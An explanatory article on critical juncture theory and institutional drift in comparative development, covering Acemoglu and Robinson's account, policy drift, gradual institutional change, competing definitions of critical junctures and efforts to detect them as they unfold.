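# Critical junctures, institutional drift and path dependence in comparative development

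## What the theory of critical junctures sets out to explain

Critical juncture theory is a family of explanations in political science and economics for why societies that were once similar become very different. On this view, a society's basic arrangements hardly change for long periods, until a large shock briefly loosens them. The choices people make during this short period, the critical juncture, have unusually lasting effects. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave the idea its best-known form in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), which uses it to explain why some countries are rich and others poor.

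The theory is meant to explain a very large income gap between countries. *Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu 2025) compares the 12 richest countries with the 11 poorest, roughly the top and bottom tenths, and finds that average income per head from 2019 to 2023 was about 63 times as high in the rich group, after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. The ratio depends on what is compared. Jared Diamond, whose *Guns, Germs, and Steel* offers a rival explanation, gave a ratio of 496 in his New York Review of Books review of the Acemoglu and Robinson book, but he was comparing two countries at the extremes, Norway and Burundi, apparently without adjusting for prices. The ratio between the richest and poorest fifths of countries is about 30, according to *Popular information* (2024), the Nobel committee's account of that year's economics prize for general readers. The committee adds that the poorest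 countries have grown richer without catching up. This is puzzling because a poor country can in principle copy machines and methods that others have already paid to invent.

Acemoglu and Robinson open their book with Nogales, a town divided by a fence between Arizona and the Mexican state of Sonora. In 2012 the average household on the Arizona side had an income of about $30,000, three times the figure on the Mexican side, according to MIT News' *All the difference in the world*. The two sides have the same climate, similar food and much the same music, and many families share ancestors because the northern part once belonged to Mexico. But residents north of the fence can count on keeping what they earn and can vote out politicians they dislike. To the south, organised crime makes it risky to run a business, and corrupt politicians are hard to remove, though less so since Mexico became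 a democracy. The contrast is starker in Korea, which split in 1948. By 2012 the South was about ten times as rich as the North.

Pairs like these are useful because they have so much in common that it is hard to attribute the difference in income to climate or culture. They direct attention to the rules people live under, but they don't explain how those rules came to differ or why they stay different. Korea's division came from outside, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of drift or amplification, but most countries did not get their rules that way.

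### Institutions, and two kinds of power

Acemoglu uses "institutions" to mean a society's political and economic rules and how people interpret and enforce them in practice. Economic institutions include property rights, contract law, the courts that settle disputes, market regulation and public schooling. Political institutions determine who holds power and what limits they face. The definition includes enforcement because two countries can have nearly identical written laws but very different courts.

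One common measure is the World Bank's Rule of Law index, which runs from roughly −2 to 2 and captures how far people trust and follow the rules, and how well courts, police and contracts work. A country one point higher on the index has, on average, about two and a half times the income per head, and the index statistically accounts for about 56 per cent of the variation in (log) income across the world. This does not show which causes which, since rich countries may simply be able to afford better courts. Acemoglu, Robinson and their colleague Simon Johnson made their best-known attempt to establish the direction of causation with data on the death rates of European colonists.

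*Why Nations Fail* classifies institutions as inclusive or extractive. Inclusive institutions spread power and opportunity widely, so most people can own property, choose an occupation, start a business and have some say in who governs. Extractive institutions let a small group take resources from everyone else. A country's markets and its state can each be inclusive or extractive.

Acemoglu uses colonial Barbados to argue that secure property rights do not by themselves make a society "inclusive". English planters there held their estates, and the people they enslaved, with complete security, while most of the population did not own even their own labour. Barbados was therefore an extractive society. The difference between inclusive and extractive is also a matter of degree. Eighteenth-century Britain gave the vote to only a small minority, yet Diamond, summarising the argument, counts it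 as a big advance on the absolute monarchies of its time.

Institutions affect income mainly through incentives. A farmer or manufacturer who expects the ruler to seize the proceeds of an investment will invest less or not at all, and fewer people will try to invent anything. Extractive states can still grow for a while by adopting techniques that already exist. The Soviet economy, for example, grew by about 6 per cent a year between 1928 and 1960. Acemoglu and Robinson claim that such growth runs out because the country has no good way to encourage further innovation.

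If inclusive institutions make a country richer, somebody with power must be stopping poor countries from adopting them. De jure power is assigned by political rules, such as a constitution that gives the final word to a king or to a majority of voters. De facto power comes from wealth, organisation or the ability to threaten. Landowners who can sway a legislature and strikers who can shut down a port have de facto power, whatever the constitution provides. The same people often hold both kinds of power, and politics tends to become unstable when they do not.

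### The loop

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, connected these concepts in a loop, which Acemoglu returned to in his Nobel lecture. Political institutions and the distribution of resources both change slowly and carry over from one period to the next. Political institutions determine who has de jure power, and the distribution of resources determines who has de facto power. Together the two kinds of power determine economic institutions, because different groups want different ones and the stronger side usually gets its way. Economic institutions then determine how much the society produces and who receives it, which sets the distribution of resources in the next period. The people who hold power also shape the next period's political institutions, and the process repeats.

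Acemoglu and colleagues argue that power today shapes political rules tomorrow because groups with de facto power want to convert it into de jure power for the future. They want to do so because de facto power is often temporary. A crowd that fills the streets this month may be gone next year, and a government can drop its promises of reform once things are quiet, but the right to vote is harder to take back. The Nobel committee explains the widening of Britain's suffrage this way. Strikes and protests came before each extension, and the elite, unable to make believable promises of social reform, shared power instead, often reluctantly. Sweden decided on general suffrage in December 1918, after extensive rioting in the wake of the Russian revolution.

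Acemoglu's account of nineteenth-century South Africa can be read as an example of the same feedback loop running in the other direction. In the second half of the century, many independent Black farmers were doing well. British and Dutch colonists did not want the competition, and they wanted cheap labour for their farms and mines even more, which independent farmers would not supply. The colonists used their control of the government to move land out of Black hands, and people without land had to take the wages on offer. The economic institutions chosen by those in power thus enriched the same group and left everyone else with fewer means to resist later.

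In Australia, by contrast, many settlers were former convicts. The settlers won economic opportunities and then demanded a political voice to protect those opportunities. Within a few decades of ceasing to be a penal colony, Australia was a leader in democracy.

Acemoglu writes that the loop can produce this kind of persistence but need not. By the end of the nineteenth century a few firms, including Standard Oil and Carnegie Steel, dominated their industries in the United States and were gaining political influence to match. Through the loop, they might have closed the economy to newcomers, as a few patrician families did in Venice in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. Instead, reformers in the early twentieth century brought in antitrust laws, a federal income tax and more room for collective bargaining.

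The loop explains well why things stay as they are, and it is compatible with change, but on its own it does not predict when change will come. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its scientific background to the prize, notes the same tension: institutions persist almost by definition, yet they sometimes change, and they differ across countries. The loop also would not make two societies diverge if they entered it with the same institutions and the same distribution of resources. For that to happen, something has to create a difference between them, and something has to make that difference matter.

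### Four claims

Acemoglu and Robinson's full account adds those missing pieces. It comes to four claims:

1. **Small institutional differences arise by drift.** Similar societies slowly diverge in their rules, partly at random, because people everywhere fight over income and power and the fights do not always end the same way.
2. **Large shocks occasionally reopen settled arrangements.** A plague, a new trade route or a new technology upsets the balance of power, and choices that were closed become possible for a time.
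3. **The shock enlarges the differences.** Societies that differed only slightly respond to the same event in different ways, and come out of it much further apart than they went in.
4. **The outcome reinforces itself.** Whatever settlement emerges hands power and wealth to people who then have reasons to keep it, so the effect of the shock lasts long after the shock is over.

These claims form a single story, which readers of *Why Nations Fail* tend to accept or reject whole, but each claim could be true while another is false. Societies could drift apart and back together indefinitely without any shock making the gap permanent. A shock could reopen arrangements in a dozen countries and leave them all more alike than before. A shock could also enlarge differences that have nothing to do with drift. Acemoglu's own account of colonialism is close to this, since the initial differences that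 mattered were in disease and population density, and the disease environment had mattered less until Europeans without immunity arrived. A gap that opened in a crisis could close within two generations, and an arrangement could sustain itself for centuries without having come out of a crisis.

The four claims need different kinds of evidence. If a researcher finds that the boundaries of an old colonial labour system still show up in household incomes today, that is good evidence that an institution's effects can last. It has no bearing on whether the system arose through drift, and little on whether a different society would have responded differently to the same conquest. A historian might show convincingly that the Black Death weakened serfdom in one region and strengthened it in another, but leave open whether the difference survived for reasons internal to the institutions or because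 some later event renewed it. Scholars dispute each of the four claims, and an objection that weakens one does not necessarily weaken the others.

### Where the ideas came from

Political scientists and sociologists made the second and fourth claims well before economists took an interest. In 1967 Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan argued that upheavals such as the Reformation and the Industrial Revolution had forced European countries to settle deep conflicts, like those between church and state or between workers and employers, and that the resulting political line-ups stayed frozen for generations. They did not explain why the line-ups lasted. Arthur Stinchcombe offered an answer in 1968. He argued that what maintains an arrangement can differ from what created it, because the arrangement's own effects can reproduce it. In *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991), a study of Latin America,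 Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier arranged these ideas in a sequence that runs from the conditions before the shock, through the shock and the juncture, to an aftermath and a lasting legacy.

Economists came to similar ideas through technology. Paul David and W. Brian Arthur explained how an early and perhaps accidental lead can become very hard to reverse, with the layout of the typewriter keyboard as the standard example, and Douglass North applied the idea to institutions. When Robinson gave a talk at the London School of Economics in 1992, he and Acemoglu discovered a shared interest in a 1989 paper by North and Barry Weingast on how England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89 committed the government to repaying its loans. Johnson joined them in the late 1990s, and their work on colonial institutions followed in 2001 and 2002. *Why Nations Fail* then added drift and amplification to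 the older ideas about shocks and persistence. In 2024 the three shared the Nobel prize in economics "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity" (*Popular information*). In his Stockholm lecture that December, Acemoglu described artificial intelligence as a disruption like European colonisation and the spread of industrial technology, to which countries with slightly different institutions may respond very differently.

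## Institutional drift: how small differences between societies arise

Acemoglu and Robinson use the idea of institutional drift to explain how similar societies first begin to differ. Chapter 4 of *Why Nations Fail* compares it to genetic drift. When two groups of the same species lose contact, random changes slowly make their genes differ, even if neither group is adapting to anything. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that two similar societies diverge in much the same way.

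Conflict over matters such as taxes, land ownership and the appointment of judges corresponds to mutation in the analogy. The book's last chapter, *Understanding Prosperity and Poverty*, describes the outcomes of these conflicts as often contingent, meaning that they could have gone the other way, even when one side started with an advantage. If the nobles of one kingdom win a tax dispute that the nobles next door lose, the two kingdoms then have slightly different rules, even if they had the same wealth, climate and religion when the dispute began.

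The book is inconsistent about whether such differences accumulate. Chapter 4 describes them as cumulating, then adds that drift "does not even need to be cumulative". The last chapter says more firmly that small differences open up, disappear and reappear, as they did in Roman Britain. Britain became more like the rest of the Roman world when it acquired towns and coinage, then diverged when both largely vanished after Roman rule ended in the early fifth century. This is an awkward example of a random process, since conquest and withdrawal are large events with obvious causes, but it shows that a gap between societies can close.

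Acemoglu and Robinson also use drift to argue that geography did not determine which societies became rich. In the fifteenth century the Andes had a centralised empire, while North America had only smaller polities. On their account, the Inca state came from political innovations that could have happened in the Mississippi Valley instead. Europeans might then have conquered an empire in North America and settled a thinly populated Peru, and Peru might have become the richer region. Nobody can check this, and the gap between the Inca empire and its northern contemporaries was not small. But the argument needs a claim like this, because if geography had caused the early differences, institutions would only have passed on its effects.

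### Two societies and a coin

A small model makes the idea more exact. Suppose societies A and B each have an index, from 0 to 100, of how much power citizens have over their rulers, and both start at 50. Once a decade each society has a political fight, and a separate coin toss decides it. Heads adds a point to that society's index and tails subtracts one. Suppose also that a fifth of any existing gap closes each decade before the tosses, perhaps because neighbours copy one another. The gap then follows a simple rule:

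new gap = 0.8 × old gap + A's toss − B's toss

Five decades might go like this, with a positive gap meaning that A's citizens have more power:

| Decade | A's toss | B's toss | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | −1.5 |

A pulls ahead, nearly loses its lead and then falls behind. A historian of A could date every fight and name the winners, but would find nothing about A that made its citizens luckier than B's. After one decade, half of all such pairs differ, and the gap between them is two points. In the long run the standard deviation of the gap settles at about 2.4 points, and the gap itself can never exceed 10.

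The gaps stay small because they tend to close. Coin tosses alone would produce a typical gap of 10 points after five centuries and 20 after two thousand years, and the gap would keep growing. The biological analogy assumes isolation, which removes the most obvious reason for gaps to close. Differences can therefore remain small only if drift is very slow or the societies are not very isolated.

The model also assumes that each contest is a fair coin toss, whoever won the last one. In the feedback loop, however, winners use their gains to win again. If each victory improved the winner's odds enough, the gap between societies would widen without a shock. Acemoglu and Robinson's account therefore works best if feedback is weak while differences are small, which is an extra assumption.

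### Rules that lose their effect while staying the same

Political scientists use "drift" to mean something different. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, defined it as a change in what a policy does without any significant change in its structure. The usual example is a rule fixed in money terms, such as the US federal minimum wage, which does not rise automatically with prices. If prices rise 3 per cent a year, a minimum wage of $10 an hour buys half as much after about 24 years, though nobody has amended the law.

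Policy drift can be accidental, but Hacker's main point was that it is often deliberate. In the early 1990s, as private benefits shrank, campaigners tried to extend public health coverage in the United States, but affected interests and political conservatives defeated them. Existing programmes stayed the same while people's protection continued to decline. A researcher who counted only the laws Congress passed would record a non-event, yet the opponents of a larger welfare state had got much of what they wanted by keeping existing policy in place.

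Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, add that this kind of drift is most likely where politics is polarised, many actors can veto a change, and the law does not update automatically. In the four areas of US policy they studied, the original supporters of a policy lost out and had to adapt, and new groups formed around the problems that the outdated rule had created. Congress eventually passed major revisions in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance.

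Acemoglu and Robinson's institutional drift changes rules or their enforcement, and can be seen by comparing societies. Policy drift happens within one society when a rule stays the same but circumstances change, as when a new technology such as AI makes a law outdated. One can lead to the other. If two countries pass the same minimum wage but a late amendment in one ties it to prices, their labour markets could work quite differently decades later because of a clause that hardly anyone noticed at the time.

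### Change that needs no shock

Policy drift is one of several ways institutions can change gradually, without a crisis. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and James Mahoney and Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) describe others.

Layering means adding a new rule beside an old one, which changes how the old one works. A government that cannot cut a public pension may offer tax relief on private ones, and as better-paid workers switch to these, the public scheme loses some of its most influential supporters. Conversion means using an existing institution for a new purpose. Thelen's best-known case is German apprenticeship. An 1897 law gave organisations of master craftsmen authority over training, partly as a counterweight to the socialist labour movement. Unions later won a share in running the system, and it became central to cooperation between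 unions and employers. Displacement means that new rules replace old ones, sometimes slowly, as when merchants take their disputes to royal courts until the guild courts have no cases left.

Mahoney and Thelen expect the form of change to depend on whether defenders of a rule can block its repeal and how much latitude people have in interpreting or enforcing it. Where defenders are strong and the rule leaves little latitude, opponents tend to layer new rules on top of it. Where defenders are strong but the rule leaves a lot of latitude, it is more likely to drift. Where defenders are weak, displacement is likely if the rule leaves little latitude, and conversion is likely if it leaves a lot.

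If these writers are right, Acemoglu and Robinson's second claim, that large shocks open settled institutions to change, leaves out much of how institutions change. Germany's training system is hard to explain with a theory built on shocks, because its core survived defeat in two world wars and several changes of regime, while much of its transformation came through piecemeal adjustment. Small changes in a consistent direction can also add up, so two countries could end up far apart without any shock to widen the difference between them.

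The usual reply is that both kinds of change occur. Hacker agrees, rejecting the idea that institutions follow a single pattern of either sudden transformation or incremental adjustment. He argues that the form of change depends on the institution and its political setting. I think this reply is right, but it rules out the strong claim that institutions hardly change between shocks. It leaves the weaker claim that some lasting changes would not have happened without a shock. Scholars of gradual change have mostly studied welfare, training and labour rules in rich countries with working states, while Acemoglu and Robinson are more interested in who rules. A king's power to dismiss parliament is harder to change by layering than a pension formula is.

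### Is drift more than a name for what we can't explain?

A sceptic could say that "drift" is only a label for differences that nobody has explained. Biologists can answer the same complaint about genetic drift, a term they use more narrowly than the book does, for the effect of chance on which individuals leave offspring, and so on which gene variants become common. If a share *p* of the gene copies in a population of *N* individuals carries some variant, chance changes that share each generation with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/2*N*. Biologists can therefore calculate how much divergence chance should produce, and look for another cause, such as natural selection, when they find more. There is no such formula for institutional drift, so nobody knows how far apart chance alone should move two societies over a few centuries.

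The theory also gives little help in predicting which differences will matter. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that its predictive power is limited, and write that few people in the sixteenth century would have expected the breakthrough to inclusive institutions to come in Britain. They attribute this to the nature of history rather than to a fault in the theory. They may be right, but a theory is hard to prove wrong if it identifies the decisive small difference only after the outcome is known.

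Robinson (2025), in *Paths to the Periphery*, recalls that in his work with Acemoglu and Johnson on former colonies, the disease environment and the density of the indigenous population explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in economic institutions. The other 70 per cent is at best an upper limit on drift, because it also includes measurement error and every cause the three left out. Robinson looks for reasons for this variation rather than attributing it to chance, and finds some in power and others in what he calls normative orders, meaning shared principles about how a society ought to work. Confucius, for example, taught that an upright son covers up for a father who has stolen a sheep. A society that lives by this principle will lack the rule of law in the usual sense, because different rules apply to different people, but the cause is the principle and not chance. Each such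 explanation reduces the share of the variation that drift could account for.

The analogy with genes also leaves out people's intentions. In *Why Nations Fail*, a lecture with the same title as the book, Robinson and Acemoglu (2011) list the parts of Britain's "initial institutional drift": Magna Carta in 1215, Henry VII's creation of a monopoly of violence after 1485, the beginnings of a modern state under Henry VIII, and the Civil War of the 1640s. The people behind each of these changes knew what they wanted. The barons of 1215 meant to restrain the king, and Henry VII meant to restrain men like them. The lecture also presents these events as a long, gradual change that benefited Britain, which sounds much more cumulative than the book's last chapter allows.

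Chance can still decide outcomes that people are trying hard to control, as when the weather decides a battle. Drift requires only that the results could not have been predicted from what the societies were like beforehand. But luck is hard to tell from a lasting advantage. Suppose A's citizens win seven fights in ten because they are better organised, while B's still win half. In the coin model, A's average lead then settles at two points, slightly less than the typical gap that luck alone produces. Nobody could tell from one pair of countries which was at work, and most of the famous comparisons in this literature involve only two or three countries.

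### Differences that have causes

Dan Slater and Erica Simmons offered an alternative to drift in *Informative Regress* (2010). They call conditions "critical antecedents" if they precede a critical juncture and combine with what happens during it to produce a lasting divergence. They distinguish these from background conditions that don't help cause the divergence, and from causes that would have produced the outcome without any juncture. On this view, the earlier differences are part of the explanation, and researchers should find out where they came from.

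Costa Rica and Guatemala were both once part of the Kingdom of Guatemala, and both changed a great deal after independence, but Guatemala's institutions became much more extractive and repressive. Acemoglu attributes this partly to farm sizes and to the presence of large indigenous populations. A researcher could measure both factors as they stood before independence and check whether they had similar effects elsewhere. If such earlier conditions matter, across many pairs of countries the one with smaller farms should be less repressive more often than not, whereas there should be no such pattern if the differences arose from drift.

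The two ideas are compatible, since luck can help create an antecedent. Farm sizes have causes too, and those causes have their own, so historians have to stop tracing them somewhere. Where they stop matters a great deal to Acemoglu and Robinson. If differences in farm size trace back to soil or climate, geography regains much of the role that they deny it. Their argument would fare much better if the origin were a rebellion that nearly succeeded. The Black Death raises the same problem, because historians can ask why eastern European landlords already held more concentrated estates than English ones before 1348.

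## What counts as a critical juncture

For Acemoglu and Robinson, the Black Death was a critical juncture, which they define as a major event or combination of factors that disrupts "the existing balance of political and economic power in a nation". In his survey *Critical Junctures*, Giovanni Capoccia compares this definition with the one most political scientists use, in which a critical juncture is the period of loosened constraints that a shock may open. By the second definition, the plague of 1348 was a shock, and the juncture, if there was one, came in the following decades, when landlords and peasants fought over wages and labour duties.

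The choice of definition affects what a researcher has to prove. If the shock is the juncture, every society the plague reached went through one, and the researcher only has to explain why their outcomes differed. If the juncture is the period of openness, the researcher has to show that arrangements loosened, and in some places they may not have.

Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, warn against confusing a shock with the juncture that may follow it. In their example, the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 were the shock, and the juncture, if the United States had one, was the burst of legal change that followed. Some large shocks do not produce a juncture. The Great Depression of the 1930s did not directly contribute to the changes in Latin American labour politics that Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier studied, although it transformed economic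 policy elsewhere. A juncture can also begin without a shock.

### Three definitions

In *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, Collier and Collier (1991) defined critical junctures as "periods of significant change, which typically occur in distinct ways in different countries", and expected them to leave distinct legacies. Their study of how eight Latin American states first dealt with organised labour illustrates each step in this sequence.

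| Step | Meaning | In the Latin American study |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent conditions | The economy, society and politics before the change | How firmly landowners controlled rural workers, and how much influence they had in the state |
| Cleavage or shock | A deep conflict or sudden event that triggers the change | Growing class conflict in cities and export industries, with large strikes in several countries |
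| Critical juncture | The period of major institutional change | The state's first sustained attempt to support and shape a labour movement |
| Aftermath | The reactions through which the legacy takes shape | For example, a move to the left, then an authoritarian turn to the right, then a return towards the centre |
| Legacy | A lasting arrangement that reproduces itself | Which parties the unions supported, and whether those parties could win elections and govern |

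These junctures lasted between nine and twenty-three years, which is a long time for a "moment" of choice.

Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define critical junctures more narrowly, as "relatively short periods of time" with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". "Short" means short compared with the process that the juncture starts, so a decade could count if its effects last a century, but not if they last a year. "Heightened" means higher than before or after the juncture. The key feature is contingency, meaning that people could plausibly have chosen differently and that a different choice would have led to a different outcome.

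Capoccia and Kelemen also object to borrowing too much from the economics of technology. W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A few accidents tip the balance toward one side, and eventually everyone keeps to it. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe, governments often settled the matter. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it to much of the continent. They therefore tell researchers to look more for decisions by a few powerful people than for many small accidents.

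*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Hillel Soifer, 2009) separates two kinds of cause, an idea Soifer developed in a 2012 article. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do, and productive conditions make societies diverge while those constraints are loose. The attacks of 2001 were a permissive condition for American surveillance law because they made Congress willing to grant powers it had earlier refused. The productive conditions included a Justice Department that already wanted some of those powers and had proposals ready, and the Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks. Without productive conditions, a society goes through a crisis and then returns to normal. When only productive conditions are present, the old constraints hold and change comes slowly, if at all.

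### How critical was it?

Two historians may each claim that a different period was the decisive one for the same outcome. To compare such claims, Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures. The probability jump is how much more likely the outcome became during the juncture, with extra credit if it ended up nearly certain. Temporal leverage is how long the effect lasted relative to the juncture. They combine the two like this:

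criticalness = (P₂ − P₁) ÷ (1 − ln P₂) × ln(T₂ ÷ T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, and T₂ is the time from its end to the outcome. The natural logarithm, ln, grows more slowly as its argument rises, so events don't get enormous scores merely because they happened long ago.

Capoccia and Kelemen's main illustration is Germany in January 1933. According to the historian Henry Turner, a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but a military regime was, and the choice lay with about a dozen people. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January. Capoccia and Kelemen compare one month of decisions with a regime that lasted twelve years, but give no probabilities. If the chance of a consolidated Nazi regime rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the jump is 0.6, which divided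 by 1 − ln 0.8, or 1.22, gives 0.49. Twelve years is 144 months, and ln 144 is 4.97, so the score is 0.49 × 4.97, or about 2.4.

This means little on its own, but the formula should at least reproduce a ranking that Capoccia and Kelemen give in words. They say that decisions made years before an outcome, which raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, can be more critical than decisions made hours before, which raise it from 0.9 to 0.95. If the earlier decisions span a month and come ten years ahead, and the later ones span an hour and come ten hours ahead, the scores are 1.58 and 0.11, so the formula reproduces the ranking.

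The German example does not quite fit the formula, though. T₂ should run from the end of the juncture to the outcome, but the twelve years are how long the outcome lasted. Hitler had consolidated his dictatorship by August 1934, about 18 months after his appointment, when he took over the powers of the presidency. Using 18 months instead of twelve years lowers the score to 1.4. Capoccia and Kelemen do not want historians to calculate scores for real cases, and this example is a good reason not to. The formula is more useful for making people state their assumptions.

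Capoccia and Kelemen's other example is the European Union, which began as a treaty-based organisation and acquired something close to a constitution. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome let national judges ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. Judges, litigants and the court all found this useful, and the resulting flow of cases steadily strengthened the court. Capoccia and Kelemen count the negotiation of Article 177 as a critical juncture. They give much less weight to the rulings of 1963 and 1964, in which the court declared that European law gave individuals rights and took precedence over national law. National courts and governments accepted these doctrines only gradually, until 1979, and the court had such a strong interest in them that it would probably have announced them later if it had not done so then.

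The argument is persuasive, but it fits poorly with the advice to study powerful people. Article 177 was an incidental provision, rather like one of Arthur's small accidents. A low-level German customs official suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects.

### Near misses, and the question "critical for what?"

If a critical juncture is a period in which more than one outcome was possible, one possible outcome is that nothing changes. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a near miss. Several European democracies between the world wars faced crises much like those that destroyed democracy elsewhere, and survived because leaders made particular decisions at the right time. A researcher who studied only the collapses could not tell which decisions mattered, since leaders in the surviving democracies might have made the same ones.

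This is why P₁ is the lowest probability during the juncture. If a democracy's chance of surviving the decade falls from 95 to 40 per cent in a crisis and then recovers to 95, the jump is 0.55 when measured from the low point, but zero when only the probabilities before and after the crisis are compared.

Collier and Munck hold that a critical juncture must bring institutional innovation and leave a legacy, so a crisis that leaves institutions unchanged does not qualify. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition, which includes such crises, is better for testing theories because it lets researchers compare cases of change with cases of no change. But historians who use it need more evidence. They must show that people considered an alternative and only narrowly rejected it, since otherwise any uneventful year could count as a critical juncture.

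A period is a critical juncture only in relation to a particular institution. A country's party system can be in flux while its form of government is secure, and a welfare programme can face a turning point when the rest of politics is calm. The collapse of 1945 was a critical juncture for Germany's political regime, but the country's apprenticeship system kept its core. The claim that 1945 was "a critical juncture for Germany" therefore can't be checked until someone names the institution.

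### When nothing locks in

Germany also raises a harder problem for the theory, which expects a long stable period to follow a critical juncture. Between 1918 and 1949 Germany went from an empire to a democratic republic, then to a dictatorship, a military occupation and finally two separate states. Each change opened real choices, but the resulting arrangements did not last. Michael Bernhard, in a 2015 article on the limits of path dependence, called this pattern chronic instability.

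One response is that instability can be a legacy. Collier and Munck cite Guillermo O'Donnell's account of Argentine politics from the 1950s to the 1970s, which he called an "impossible game". The Peronists, followers of the former president Juan Perón, had enough votes to win free elections, but the army would not let them govern. Governments could ban them and lose legitimacy, or admit them and risk a coup. Regimes kept falling for the same reason, so the instability was a lasting pattern.

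Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, whose work Capoccia discusses, offer a mechanism for this. Where rules often change or officials do not enforce them, people expect the next set of rules to fail as well, so they do not build careers, firms or organisations around them. Few people then lose much when the rules change again. Levitsky and Murillo think that this makes much of the theory a poor guide to developing countries. That is a serious problem for Acemoglu and Robinson, who most want to explain the poverty of those countries. Their best defence is that extractive institutions may survive changes to the formal constitution. This is sometimes true, but it needs showing in each case, because if whatever stayed the same can always be called "the institution", no country can count as chronically unstable.

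### Choices or conditions?

The theory seems to rest on two conflicting requirements. For Acemoglu and Robinson, small earlier differences must shape how a shock affects each society, while for Capoccia and Kelemen, the outcome must depend on choices. If prior conditions decide the outcome, the choices were not decisive, and the juncture is only the date on which older causes took effect. If prior conditions do not decide it, the small differences explain little, and historians can explain the outcome only by what particular leaders happened to do.

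There is good evidence that existing conditions shape what happens at a critical juncture, and also that politicians' decisions do. The Colliers found that how Latin American states dealt with labour corresponded substantially to how much control landowners already had over rural workers, and Slater and Simmons generalise the point with their concept of critical antecedents. But favourable conditions often do not lead to change. Capoccia describes Thomas Ertman's study of Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote. Demand for reform dated from the mid-eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in wartime. Ertman argues that reform came when it did because of decisions by a few politicians, especially Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington, between 1827 and 1835.

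In Stathis Kalyvas's account of Christian democratic parties, neither the Catholic Church nor conservative politicians wanted such parties in the late nineteenth century, but their manoeuvres against anticlerical liberals created them in several countries. France had the right conditions, but no such party appeared there. This case counts against both the view that conditions determine the outcome and the view that people's intentions do, since neither predicted the result.

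Part of the dispute is about the word "contingent". Capoccia uses it to mean that people have a real choice within a range of realistic options fixed by earlier conditions, not that the outcome is random. García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019), call an event contingent if well-specified expectations did not predict it. They would measure this by the share of possible worlds in which the event does not happen, so an event with a 20 per cent chance of occurring is 80 per cent contingent. For them, a critical event must also be an important cause of the outcome. Nobody can count possible worlds, but under this definition contingency depends on what we expected, so a better theory could reduce it.

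A probabilistic reading partly reconciles the two sides. Suppose two societies face the same shock, and slightly stronger towns give A a 60 per cent chance of ending up with inclusive institutions, against 40 per cent for B. If the outcomes are independent, A alone becomes inclusive 36 per cent of the time, B alone does so 16 per cent of the time, and they end up alike in the other 48 per cent. Prior conditions matter here, and so do choices, because either society could go either way. But the expected divergence happens in only about a third of such pairs, so A's stronger towns are a weak explanation of any one pair's outcome.

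If the chances are instead 90 and 10 per cent, the expected divergence happens 81 per cent of the time, and the towns explain it well. The choices made during the juncture then have little effect on the outcome. Both claims can therefore be true, but they can't both be strong about the same outcome in the same pair of societies. How the chances depend on earlier differences is an empirical question, and answering it takes many comparable cases. Collier and Munck also recommend leaving this question to evidence rather than building either view into the definition.

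### Naming junctures after the fact

Historians usually identify critical junctures in hindsight. They start with a lasting arrangement, trace it back to its origin and call the origin critical. Collier and Munck explicitly require a critical juncture to have left a legacy. Under this rule, critical junctures have lasting effects by definition, so no evidence could show that they don't.

Identifying critical junctures afterwards distorts comparisons because it means selecting cases by their outcome, as Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman (2024) point out in *Experiments about institutions*. It also prevents researchers from studying what people believed at the time. Those beliefs matter because whether people join a protest or obey a new government depends on what they expect others to do.

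It is also unclear how long to wait before calling something a critical juncture. In *The World Changed Today!* (2017), named after a remark he made to David Collier on the morning of the 2001 attacks, Sidney Tarrow asks whether anyone can recognise a juncture at the time. Kenneth Roberts argues that the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s were a critical juncture for Latin American party systems, but Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman replied in 2017, some twenty years after the reforms, that it was too early to tell. Even a long legacy isn't conclusive, because a cause that operates continuously can look like the legacy of something that happened long ago. Workers in isolated Latin American mines and oilfields struck often for decades, and part of the reason may have been that they were still working in isolated places.

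One remedy is to define junctures by what people could see at the time. Callen, Weigel and Yuchtman propose looking for deep uncertainty about future institutions. A system is stable if nearly everyone expects elections to decide who governs in five years, but it may be at a juncture if people disagree widely. *Spotting Social Change In Real Time*, a summary of their research, gives an example from Afghanistan, where NATO asked 11,500 people every quarter whether the army would defeat the Taliban. In 2008 only 40 per cent thought it would, and the Taliban took Kabul thirteen years later. The survey seems to have picked up something real, but thirteen years is a long time for a juncture to last, and uncertainty about the future doesn't show that anyone's choices had much influence over it.

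Callen, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold*, trained a classifier based on a large language model to find newspaper articles expressing uncertainty about institutions. They ran it on 11.95 million articles from the Times of London, concentrating on 1900 to 2019. The resulting index rises in some periods when no formal change followed, as a measure that includes near misses should. It also signalled the First World War earlier than established indices of geopolitical and economic risk did. By the paper's estimate, institutional uncertainty in the United States and Britain is now as high as in the early 1940s.

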